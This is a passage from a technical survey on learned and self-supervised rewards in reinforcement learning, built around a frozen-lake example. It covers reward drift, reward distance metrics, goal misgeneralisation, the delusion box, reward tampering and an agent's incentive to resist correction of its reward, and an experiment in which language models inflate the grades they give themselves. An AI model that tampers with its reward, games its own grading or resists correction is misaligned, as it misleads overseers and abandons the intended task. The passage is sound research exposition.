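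Reflecting the lake across the diagonal from square 1 to square 9 swaps 2 with 4, 3 with 7, and 6 with 8, and leaves 1, 5 and 9 in place. If "right" is also swapped with "down", and "left" with "up", every move works as before. For example, moving right from 5 leads to 6, and its mirror image, moving down from 5, leads to 8. Both destinations end the episode, and the agent still starts on square 1.

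Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, define a symmetry of a decision process as a relabelling g of its states and actions that preserves both the transition probabilities and the rewards. Here the agent has yet to find its reward, so only the condition on transitions applies:

p(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)) = p(s′ | s, a)

Now take any rule that computes a value V(s; p) for each square s from the dynamics p, which here include the starting square. The rule treats relabelled worlds alike if renaming the squares and moves changes only the names in its answer:

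V(g(s); g(p)) = V(s; p)

The reflection leaves the dynamics as they were, so g(p) = p and the condition becomes

V(g(s); p) = V(s; p)

If s is square 6, then g(s) is square 8, so the rule must give both squares the same value. The proof doesn't apply to a rule such as "prefer the higher number", but only because that rule depends on how somebody numbered the squares.

The proof is a special case of a lemma that Xie and Smidt (2024) use for neural networks in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*: if a function treats relabelled inputs alike, its output has at least as much symmetry as its input. Physicists know the idea as Curie's principle, which holds that any asymmetry in the effects must already exist in the causes. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) proves the principle for networks of this kind.

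The active inference agent without preferences scored 50.03 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 49.70 to 50.35), which fits this result. It could observe the score, but "positive" and "negative" were only labels to it, so the reflection could swap them along with the squares.

An agent that values the two squares equally will score 50 only if it also has a reason to visit one of them and chooses between them without favouring either. Sajid and colleagues also ran a Q-learning agent with every reward set to zero. It too had no reason to prefer either square, but it settled into a loop, used all 15 moves and scored 0.

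Engineers often build symmetries into agents because an agent that treats mirror-image situations as one has less to learn. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) relies on symmetric pairs of states and actions having the same optimal value, which holds only if the reward has the symmetry too. If the Frisbee always lay on square 6, a network that had the reflection built in and took only the agent's position as input could never learn to prefer that square to its mirror image.

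### What can break the symmetry

A rule can value goals and holes differently if the state includes labels for what lies on each square. Mazouz and colleagues describe a state as a board position, which includes these labels as well as where the agent stands. With the two arrangements included, the lake has 18 states, and the reflection sorts them into 9 pairs. The reflection now always exchanges a goal with a goal and a hole with a hole, so a rule can give them different values. But it doesn't have to, because the labels may serve only as names. Somebody has to attach values to them, as Sajid and colleagues did with log-preferences of 4 and −4.

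An agent's history can also break the symmetry. Xie and Smidt compare two ways of magnetising a piece of metal. In a strong external field, the metal's regions line up with the field. When the metal cools without a field, each region still becomes magnetic, but in a random direction. The counting rule resembles the second case. The rule favours neither square, but an agent that happens to reach square 6 more often learns to prefer it, and an agent with the mirror-image history learns to prefer square 8. If exploration favours neither square, these histories are equally likely, so experience doesn't make the intended preference more likely, and half of the agents that form a preference should become hole-seekers.

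The designer can break the symmetry without writing any reward, for example by moving the start to square 3. Square 6 is then one move away and square 8 is three. Suppose the agent wanders at random with no time limit, and let h₂ and h₃ be its chances of reaching 6 before 8 from squares 2 and 3. From squares 1 and 5, which lie on the diagonal, the chance is one half. Ignoring moves that leave the agent in place,

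h₃ = (h₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ = (½ + ½ + h₃)/3

The solution is h₃ = 0.8, so four out of five agents would reach square 6 first. Counting would tend to make those agents prefer whatever is there.

### The assumptions behind the methods

Each way of computing a reward works only if the world, or the agent's access to it, has certain properties:

| Assumption | Methods that need it | A case where it fails |
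|---|---|---|
| What is frequent is good | Counting, surprise minimisation, the self-prior | An agent that keeps falling into the hole |
| The agent survives long enough to gather data | Surprise minimisation with a presence signal | A bird that crashes at once and keeps recording its absence |
| Sensors register what matters | All | A lake agent that observes its square but not the score |
| Categories separate the outcomes that matter | Counting | Pepper's four reward categories, in which neutral tiles dominate |
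| The world model is accurate | All methods that plan | A planner that pursues an impossible target |
| The world changes slowly | Counting | A lake where the goal and the hole change places |
| The agent can influence the outcome | Empowerment, surprise minimisation | Ice so slippery that every move has a random result |

The first assumption has the least support, as the lake agent's repeated falls showed. In their paper on Pepper, Sajid and colleagues themselves mention that accumulated preferences and habits may conflict with objective goals, as in kleptomania.

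Whether the survival assumption holds depends partly on when recording stops. The Flappy Bird agent of Ovalle and Lucas survived about 19 steps in its shortest early attempts. Even that would not have been enough if the agent had kept recording zeros for 20 steps after the crash.

An agent's sensors limit what it can prefer. A lake agent that observes only its position might learn to prefer square 6 because it has often been there, but it can't learn to prefer the Frisbee. After the goal and the hole change places, the agent would keep walking to square 6 and fall in.

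The designer can make categories too coarse, as in Pepper, or too fine. If every camera image had its own category, almost no image would occur twice and the counts would barely differ. An inaccurate model can have the same effect as coarse categories. If the encoder gave the Frisbee and the hole the same code, every fall would also strengthen the agent's preference for the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues warn that without a suitable model, Pepper's preferences might not match what the agent observes.

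The more an agent has already counted, the more slowly the world has to change for the agent to keep up. When Sajid and colleagues first swapped the goal and the hole, at episode 21, the reinforcement learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian agent among them then needed longer after each further swap, because its old counts had grown. Preference counts are equally slow to reverse. After 100 episodes that end on square 6, another 100 have to end on square 8 before the two counts are equal. Surprise minimisation, by contrast, requires an unstable world.

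An agent can also learn a preference it cannot act on. If the Frisbee has usually been on square 8, the agent may come to prefer it there. But none of the agent's moves can change where the Frisbee is, so this preference adds the same amount to the score of every plan.

### What the designer still supplies

Someone who writes no reward function still makes at least six choices that affect what the agent will prefer.

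Sensors and categories determine which outcomes can have different values, and the learning rate determines how much each experience changes the agent's preferences. The lake agent's counts for the hole and the goal both started at 1. After five falls that each added 1 to the hole's count, the agent's preferences made the hole 6 times as probable as the goal. The ratio would have been 1.5 if each fall had added 0.1, and 51 if each had added 10. The initial counts also affect the ratio. If both had started at 5, five falls that each added 1 would have given a ratio of only 2, although neither starting point favors the hole or the goal.

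The starting state influences which outcomes the agent meets first, as the move to square 3 showed. Pepper's changing maps showed that the training environment determines what can become familiar to the agent. Because the experimenters had frozen Pepper's world model, Pepper could only form preferences using distinctions the model had already learned.

The last choice is the rule that turns counts into rewards. An agent with the same counts but a rule that rewards improbable outcomes would prefer the goal to the hole, and its experience doesn't determine which rule it should have.

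### Whether such an agent has no external designer

Sajid and colleagues write that in Pepper, preferences come from the agent rather than from the environment's "designer". Their lake paper also treats reward as a property of the creature that makes an observation.

This is correct in one respect, since only its history explains why a particular lake agent seeks the hole and not the Frisbee.

An agent that learns its own reward might have had other preferences if its designer had chosen a different starting square, sensor or rule. Ovalle and Lucas concede that active inference seems, in principle, to replace much of the work of designing rewards with the work of specifying preferred outcomes. They add that living things get their initial preferences from evolution, whereas an artificial agent has no evolutionary past. A designer could leave some of the settings to an outer selection process,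 but would then have to choose what that process selects for.

The claim is therefore too strong. The designer influences the agent's preferences without specifying them, which makes that influence harder to check. A log-preference of 4 for the Frisbee shows what the agent is meant to do much more clearly than a learning rate of 0.1 and a start on square 3, even though those settings may affect whether the agent ends up in the hole.

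### Why behaviour does not identify preferences

An agent could learn the missing values by watching people, through inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires assumptions about how a person turns wishes into actions.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. Together these produce the person's policy:

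π = p(R)

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose someone on the lake walks right, right and down to the Frisbee on square 6. At least five explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| The Frisbee | Chooses the best plan |
| Anything but the Frisbee | Chooses the worst plan |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the best next step |
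| Not to make these moves | Takes the worst next step |

Any reward function fits the observed policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation doesn't help. From an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they conclude that whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the behaviour.

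The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
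2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table.
3. Those explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair.

If the shortest pair took 10,000 bits and the extra instructions took 100, each of these explanations would need at most 10,100 bits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first, although a helper that acted on it would keep the Frisbee away from the person.

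Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much longer than these, because their argument for this part is less formal. A reasonable explanation has to include the details of where people go wrong. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

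They conclude that an observer needs beliefs that observation alone can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions" and compare the result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of entropy, H(R, p) > H(π), which means that the reward and planner together contain more information than the policy. It also says that an observer who knew both the planner and the policy could deduce the reward. This can't hold for every planner, because if a planner ignores the reward, its policy contains no information about the reward.

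### How this differs from the symmetry argument

The symmetry argument starts from the dynamics of a world in which nobody has yet acted and shows that two squares must have equal value. It applies only to symmetric worlds, and one meaningful label is enough to avoid its conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann start from complete knowledge of a person's behaviour and show that, in any world, many different reward functions fit it. Seeing a person walk to square 6 breaks the lake's symmetry, but it does not show whether the person wanted to be there.

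The symmetry argument limits agents that compute a reward from dynamics alone, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits agents that learn a reward from people. The second group includes the language-model reward that Li and colleagues derived from next-token scores, since they made the normative assumption that the people who wrote the text were nearly optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not prevent a designer from finding out what a lake agent prefers, because the agent's planner and preferences are separate parts of its code.

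### Replies to the result

The main objection is that the reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest one available. If people's behaviour comes from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain both. The other explanations would then be slightly longer, because they start from the policy and add instructions. A pair that contains more information than the policy also isn't necessarily more complex, since every program that generates a policy contains some information that the policy does not.

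A related objection is that the same argument would show that Occam's razor fails in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could use a degenerate pair, such as empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens.

Armstrong's later *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same case more simply. Preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the observer has to get the rest from another source. This does not fully answer the first objection, that more information need not mean a longer program. A better answer is that a reasonable pair also determines how far the person falls short in each situation. For the degenerate pairs, that shortfall is either zero or the same at every step. A program that produces both the policy and a detailed record of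 mistakes will usually be longer than one that produces the policy alone, unless there is a simple way to compute the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a method, though one may exist.

The comparison with physics is weaker because a physicist mainly wants predictions, and two pairs that predict the same events are equally useful for predicting. Two explanations of the walk to square 6, however, can lead a helper to do opposite things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict what they do and attributing preferences to satisfy them.

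The objections are weakest against the point about reversed rewards. Even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest, the reversed version would be only a few instructions longer, and the choice of programming language can change lengths by more than that. A designer could rule out reversed planners and the other explanations in the table by hand, but other implausible explanations would still fit.

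Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve on the usual assumption that people are nearly rational: adding known biases to the model of the planner by hand, or learning the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several common models of behaviour, and which errors in those models are harmless. It argues that completely eliminating ambiguity and error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

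## How a learned reward drifts from the intended objective

When an agent that should fetch the Frisbee walks into the hole, three different faults could be responsible. Its learned reward may be higher for the hole, as it was for the hole-seekers. Its reward may be right while its policy pursues something else. Or its planner may have expected to find the Frisbee because the world model was wrong. A designer can tell these faults apart by checking what the world model predicted and what reward the agent computes after the fall:

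| Fault | Outcome the world model predicts | Reward the agent computes after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward differs from the intended one | Hole | High |
| Policy pursues something other than its reward | Hole | Low |
| Planner exploits an error in the model | Frisbee | Low |

Reward drift is a growing gap between the learned reward and the intended one. A designer who mistakes a fault in the policy or the world model for drift will change the reward function instead of fixing the fault.

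### Goal misgeneralisation

Suppose the Frisbee is on square 8 throughout training. A policy that has learned to go to square 8 gets the same reward as one that has learned to go to the Frisbee. If the Frisbee and the hole then swap places, the first policy still navigates correctly to square 8, where it falls into the hole. The reward function is still correct and penalises the fall, but the policy no longer follows it.

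This is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it with agents trained on Procgen, a set of environments that a program generates in many variations to help agents generalise. The agents still failed when the researchers changed the environments slightly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this kind of failure happens only if the training environments are too alike or a stand-in accompanies the goal in training but not later. Square 8 is such a stand-in.

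More varied training reduced the problem in the 2021 experiments, but the designer has to think of the right things to vary. Moving the Frisbee between squares 6 and 8 would reveal the flaw in the policy above, but varying the colour of the ice would not.

The 2021 paper also found that the actor and the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different stand-ins for the intended objective. Dreamer agents train both networks, so they could misgeneralise even with an accurate reward predictor. A planner that scores every imagined outcome with the reward itself has no trained policy that could misgeneralise.

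### Measuring the gap by regret

The most direct measure of a bad reward is regret, the return that the agent loses by following it:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

J is the average return under the intended reward, π* is the best policy for the intended reward, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned one. If only the final square counts, and the Frisbee is worth 4, the ice 0 and the hole −4, a policy that ends in the hole has a regret of 4 − (−4) = 8.

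Measuring regret requires training a policy on the learned reward, which is slow and can mislead, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward looks bad if the training fails, and the test can miss a bad reward's errors if they don't matter in the test environment. For example, an agent that ranks the Frisbee first, the hole second and the ice last still fetches the Frisbee, so it has no regret until it can't reach the Frisbee and heads for the hole.

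### Distances between reward functions

Comparing the learned and intended reward functions directly avoids training a policy, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values enormously but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward scaled down almost to zero hardly differs from its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

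Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores changes that can't affect the best policy. One such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. The additions cancel along a trajectory, so in the long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every plan. EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

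C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. If a reward depends only on where the agent arrives, the standard form simply subtracts the average, which makes the lake easy to work out by hand. The intended rewards are again 4, 0 and −4, and the sample contains the three outcomes equally often:

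| Learned reward for Frisbee, ice, hole | ρ | D | Regret | Regret if the Frisbee is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, −8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, −4, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| −2.08, −2.08, −0.29 (after five falls) | −0.87 | 0.97 | 8 | 4 |

The third row is the agent that ranks the hole above the ice. EPIC detects the error even when regret is zero.

The last row would also have a distance of 0.97 after a single fall, because the correlation in EPIC ignores how strong a preference is. More falls strengthen the preference for the hole but don't change the order or relative spacing of the three values. Ignoring strength is suitable for an agent that always takes the best plan. But an active inference agent that samples its plans goes to the hole more often as the preference grows, so EPIC would not measure all of its drift.

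Gleave and colleagues also compared two rewards on a grid of nine squares with a cliff. Both rewards lead to the same path when moves always work, but one leads to a detour away from the edge when the agent can slip. The distance between the rewards is 0.27, although tests without slipping would show no difference in behaviour.

They prove that a small distance guarantees a small regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

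‖R‖ is the typical size of the intended reward, and K measures how well the sample covers what the two best policies do. If either policy makes some move ten times as often as it appears in the sample, K is at least 10. The guarantee is loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.9 and D = 0.01, the limit is 16 times the typical reward, but an agent that earned the typical reward at every step would collect only 10 times the typical reward in total.

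In practice too, a wrong reward can measure as close to the true one if the sample rarely covers the states where they differ. In a maze where the agent has to go round a wall, a constructed reward called Mirage equals the true one except near a distant spot that gives more reward than the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot. Measured on random exploration, Mirage had a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the four learned rewards in the test. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the sample mixed random moves with an expert's, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40.

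A very broad sample can also be a problem, because the standard form combines states at random and so includes transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on these transitions because it wasn't trained on them, and uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

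### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful guarantee would limit regret relative to the difference between the best and worst returns the agent could get. EPIC's guarantee instead scales with the size of the reward, which shaping can inflate without changing the agent's choices.

Their STARC distances (short for standardised reward comparison) also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible results of one action. If a move leads to the Frisbee or the hole with equal chance, rewards of 4 and −4 for the two results are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 0, because the average for the move is the same. After removing this difference and any shaping, STARC divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the two results are. For every STARC distance d, there are positive constants L and U such that

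L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d

where regret is a fraction of the range from the worst to the best return. The worst case covers any change of policy that the learned reward approves, not only a change to its best policy. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret, and any other measure with this property must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The distance between two rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.856 when measured with a STARC metric and 0.778 when measured with EPIC. In a continuous task with a simulated arm, however, sampling noise gave two equivalent rewards an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. The opposite reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. They are therefore better for comparing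 rewards than for certifying that a single reward matches the intended one.

All these distances require a formula for the intended reward, which a designer who turned to self-supervision may not have. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would not help with the agents on the lake that learn preferences by counting, because those that seek holes and those that seek the Frisbee would form two groups of about the same size.

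### Preferences that produce their own evidence

The first cause of drift is feedback. Sajid and colleagues point out that in Pepper, an agent's learned preferences guide its behaviour, which then produces the data from which it learns its next preferences.

The simplest model of such a loop is Pólya's urn. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. On the lake, the two colours stand for the hole and the Frisbee, both counts start at 1, and the agent picks each destination with probability proportional to its count.

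After two episodes there are three possibilities:

- Two falls: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓
- One fall and one Frisbee, in either order: 2 × ½ × ⅓ = ⅓
- Two Frisbees: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓

Any particular sequence with k falls in n episodes has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The probability of exactly k falls is the product of the two, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 100 episodes, every number of falls from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

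Each agent's share of falls settles at some value, because one more episode barely changes a large count. That value is uniformly random between 0 and 1, so half of all agents end up choosing one destination more than 75% of the time. Early luck has a large effect. For example, an agent that falls in eight of its first ten episodes has only a 3% chance of choosing the Frisbee more often than falling in the long run.

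An agent that always chooses the larger count repeats the first outcome it meets forever. With no initial bias, half of these agents are hole-seekers after one episode. Pepper lies in between. It draws a random set of preferences from its Dirichlet distribution and then takes the plan that scores best. With two outcomes, one draw per episode and counts of n and 1, it repeats the more frequent outcome with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that it never tries the other outcome after the first episode is

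¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.58

The urn model leaves out curiosity and assumes that both destinations are equally easy to reach, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular agent will behave. Pepper's behaviour on an unchanging map is consistent with this mechanism, but ten agents per setting are too few to test the distribution. Language models that train on their own majority votes provide more recent evidence of such loops.

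Random exploration weakens the loop only slowly. If the agent ignores its counts in 10% of episodes and picks a destination by coin toss, the average gap between its share of falls and 50% shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of episodes. Halving the gap therefore takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. The agent eventually becomes indifferent between the Frisbee and the hole, rather than preferring the Frisbee, and keeps falling into the hole in the meantime. Discarding old counts also weakens the loop, as it did for Pepper, but it prevents the agent from forming any lasting preference.

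### When the encoder changes

Many self-supervised rewards take latent states as input. If the agent retrains its encoder as it learns, the same situation can receive a different reward even though the agent's preferences have not changed.

Suppose an agent's world model uses code 17 for the Frisbee and code 23 for the hole, and the agent has counted the first code 40 times and the second twice. Retraining then swaps the codes, so that 17 stands for the hole and 23 for the Frisbee. The rest of the world model adjusts to the swap, so it predicts as well as before. But the counts are still attached to the old numbers, so the agent now prefers the hole by ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Training does nothing to prevent this, because it penalises poor predictions and the model predicts equally well with either numbering.

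Rewards based on latent distance have the same weakness. If the agent stored its goal as the point (1, 2), and the retrained encoder now maps the image of the goal to (2, 1), an agent standing on the goal gets a reward of −2. Some other place may now get the maximum reward of 0.

A complete swap is an extreme case, and the evidence on gradual change is mixed. Berseth and colleagues kept training their encoder and found no harm, while Mantiuk and colleagues' Dreamer agent kept mistaking familiar places for new ones. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, note that the distribution of latent features shifts as the data and the world model change. They had to keep training the networks that measured this distribution but did not isolate the effect of the shift.

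Freezing the encoder, as Sajid and colleagues did, removes the problem. But the agent then can't learn to distinguish anything new, which is a serious drawback if it hasn't yet seen the whole environment. Alternatively, the agent can store the original images and recompute its counts and goals after each retraining. This takes memory and computing time, and it fails if the new encoder gives the Frisbee and the hole the same code.

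This kind of drift is easier to detect than the others because a designer doesn't need to know the intended reward. The designer can use the same recorded images to compute the reward before and after retraining, then measure the EPIC distance between the two versions.

### Plans that score well because the model is wrong

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to find plans whose scores are too high, and the overestimate grows as it searches more plans. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans will have a predicted score of 1.54 on average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

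The mistake can be in the dynamics, as with unreachable targets, or in the reward, as with Mirage. A model can also exploit errors in a much larger learned judge, as in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*.

Gupta and Lee tried to limit the damage in DreamerV3, which normally relies on 14 imagined steps when it trains. At each step, the training target G combines the predicted reward r, the critic's estimate V for the next state, and the target G′ for the rest of the imagined sequence:

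G = r + γ[(1 − λg)V + λgG′]

The constant λ is 0.95. The gate g is 1 in ordinary DreamerV3. When it falls to 0, the target ignores the rest of the sequence and uses the critic's estimate instead. Gupta and Lee lower the gate when a signal computed from the latent features suggests that the sequence is leaving familiar territory. A hard gate switches from 1 to 0 at one point, and a soft gate falls gradually. These are the final returns, averaged over ten runs:

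| Task | DreamerV3 | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 946 | 944 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Cheetah, running | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger, turning an object | 823 | 924 | 825 |
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

(The discussion of Pong in the text contradicts the table and puts ordinary DreamerV3 slightly ahead at the end.)

The gains on three tasks are consistent with the idea that long imagined sequences mislead the agent, but they don't prove it. On the cheetah task, training the extra networks without using the gate already improved on DreamerV3. Gupta and Lee also say they haven't shown that the signal identifies inaccurate predictions. The method makes the agent rely less on its model and more on its critic, which also makes mistakes. It doesn't save computing time, since the agent still imagines every sequence to the end.

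Earlier methods take other precautions. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) keeps imagined sequences short and starts them from real states. MOPO, which is for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL ends an imagined sequence with a penalty when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. These penalties conflict with curiosity, which rewards the agent for going where the model is uncertain. An agent can explore first and be cautious later, as Plan2Explore's separate phases would allow, but a cautious agent will also pass up good options it has never tried.

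### The delusion box

An agent can also raise its reward by changing what it perceives. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with the output of a program it chooses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their argument that agents that seek reward, pursue a goal or try to predict correctly would all use the box, and notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

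The reasoning depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the box exists. In a simple version, an agent earns 0.5 per step honestly and would earn 1 per step with the box. Looking for the box takes one step and earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the box exists, looking is worthwhile once it has more than 101 steps left. An agent with a long future will therefore look even if it is almost sure there is no box.

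Prediction-seeking agents use the box because its output is easier to predict than the world. Knowledge-seeking agents have less reason to use it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that they may prefer the real environment if they can't predict it and the box can't produce truly random observations, since an agent learns little from a program it supplied itself.

The same reasoning applies to the self-supervised rewards above. These results follow from the formulas and not from experiments:

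| Reward | What the agent could show itself | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sensations | The same image at every step | Surprise approaches zero |
| Latent distance to a goal | The goal picture | Distance is zero |
| Prediction error | Random images | Error stays high, as with a noisy television |
| Ensemble disagreement | Random images | Disagreement fades as the models learn the average |
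| Empowerment, measured on observations | Any of the nine squares at will | 3.17 bits instead of at most 2 for one move |

For an agent that seeks familiar sensations, the box is a dark room that it can build anywhere.

### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with its reward function, by rewriting the code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, as with the delusion box. In both cases, the reward the agent observes stops tracking the intended task.

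Their analysis represents the agent's decisions, the things they affect and the reward in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. However capable the agent is, it can have an incentive to influence something for its own reward only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to the reward. A path shows only that the incentive is possible.

The running example is a grid world where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version in which stepping on certain squares switches a reward setting between +1 and −1. With one diamond and three rocks, an honest agent can earn a reward of 1. If the agent first switches the setting for rocks and then pushes everything into the goal area, it observes a reward of 4, while the intended reward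 is −2.

One countermeasure is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by switching the setting, because the current function still subtracts reward for rocks. However, such an agent may resist having its reward function corrected, because it would judge the results of the correction by the uncorrected function.

This remedy is particularly awkward for an agent that is supposed to learn its reward. A surprise-minimising agent can learn to seek shelter by deliberately accounting for how its actions will change its density model. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, this is a path from the agent's decisions through its reward function to its reward. Judging everything by the current density would remove the path, but the agent could then no longer plan for a shelter that isn't yet familiar.

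A designer can guard against input tampering by basing the reward on the state that the world model infers instead of on the observation. An agent that knows it is looking at the output of a box then gets no reward for a picture of the Frisbee. This protection depends on the model's accuracy, because an agent that mistakes the picture for a real Frisbee will still reward itself.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a third option, pessimism. An agent that gets its reward from an operator at a keyboard can't be sure whether the reward is the operator's satisfaction or whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent rates each plan by the plausible model in which that plan does worst, so it gives seizing the keyboard a low rating, because doing so is worth little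 if the reward is the operator's satisfaction. The drawback is that it also avoids many harmless actions whose results are uncertain.

### A language model that grades itself

Africa and Ting (2025) tested self-produced reward experimentally in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, after first proving when tampering is the best policy. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can always tamper to earn the maximum reward of 1 per step, while honest work earns at most r < 1. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then doing the best possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is less by 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, tampering forever is worth 10 and the alternative at most 9.6. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

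They then trained two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded itself, but an external check determined its reward. In a third, it received the external reward and did not grade itself.

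When the 8-billion-parameter model set its own reward on summaries, the reward soon reached about 0.95, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer.

The smaller model kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. But this condition did not reward accuracy, so a simpler explanation is that the model could already do single-digit sums and training did not destroy the skill. The experiment is also an easy case, because the model only had to write a higher number rather than discover a way to tamper.

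Separating the grade from the reward stopped the grade inflation that the reward had caused, but the models remained overconfident. On summaries, their grades were about 0.55 above their accuracy. The separation is also a drawback for anyone who wants a self-supervised reward, because the reward now comes from an external check that somebody has to supply.

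## Tying a learned reward to the designer's objective

The frozen lake's dynamics don't distinguish the Frisbee from the hole, and a reward learned from experience can drift away from what the designer wanted. A designer who wants the Frisbee therefore has to give the agent some information from outside. There are at least four places to put it:

| Where the information enters | What people supply | What it controls |
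|---|---|---|
| A task reward, with the learned reward as guidance | A score for every outcome that matters | Which behaviour is optimal |
| A preference learned from examples | Demonstrations, or a verdict on each attempt | Behaviour in situations like the examples |
| The choice of reward rule | A score for each of many lifetimes | Average results in the worlds used for selection |
| A fixed part of the reward | A formula for each thing that must not change | Only what the formulas cover |

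### Using the learned reward as guidance

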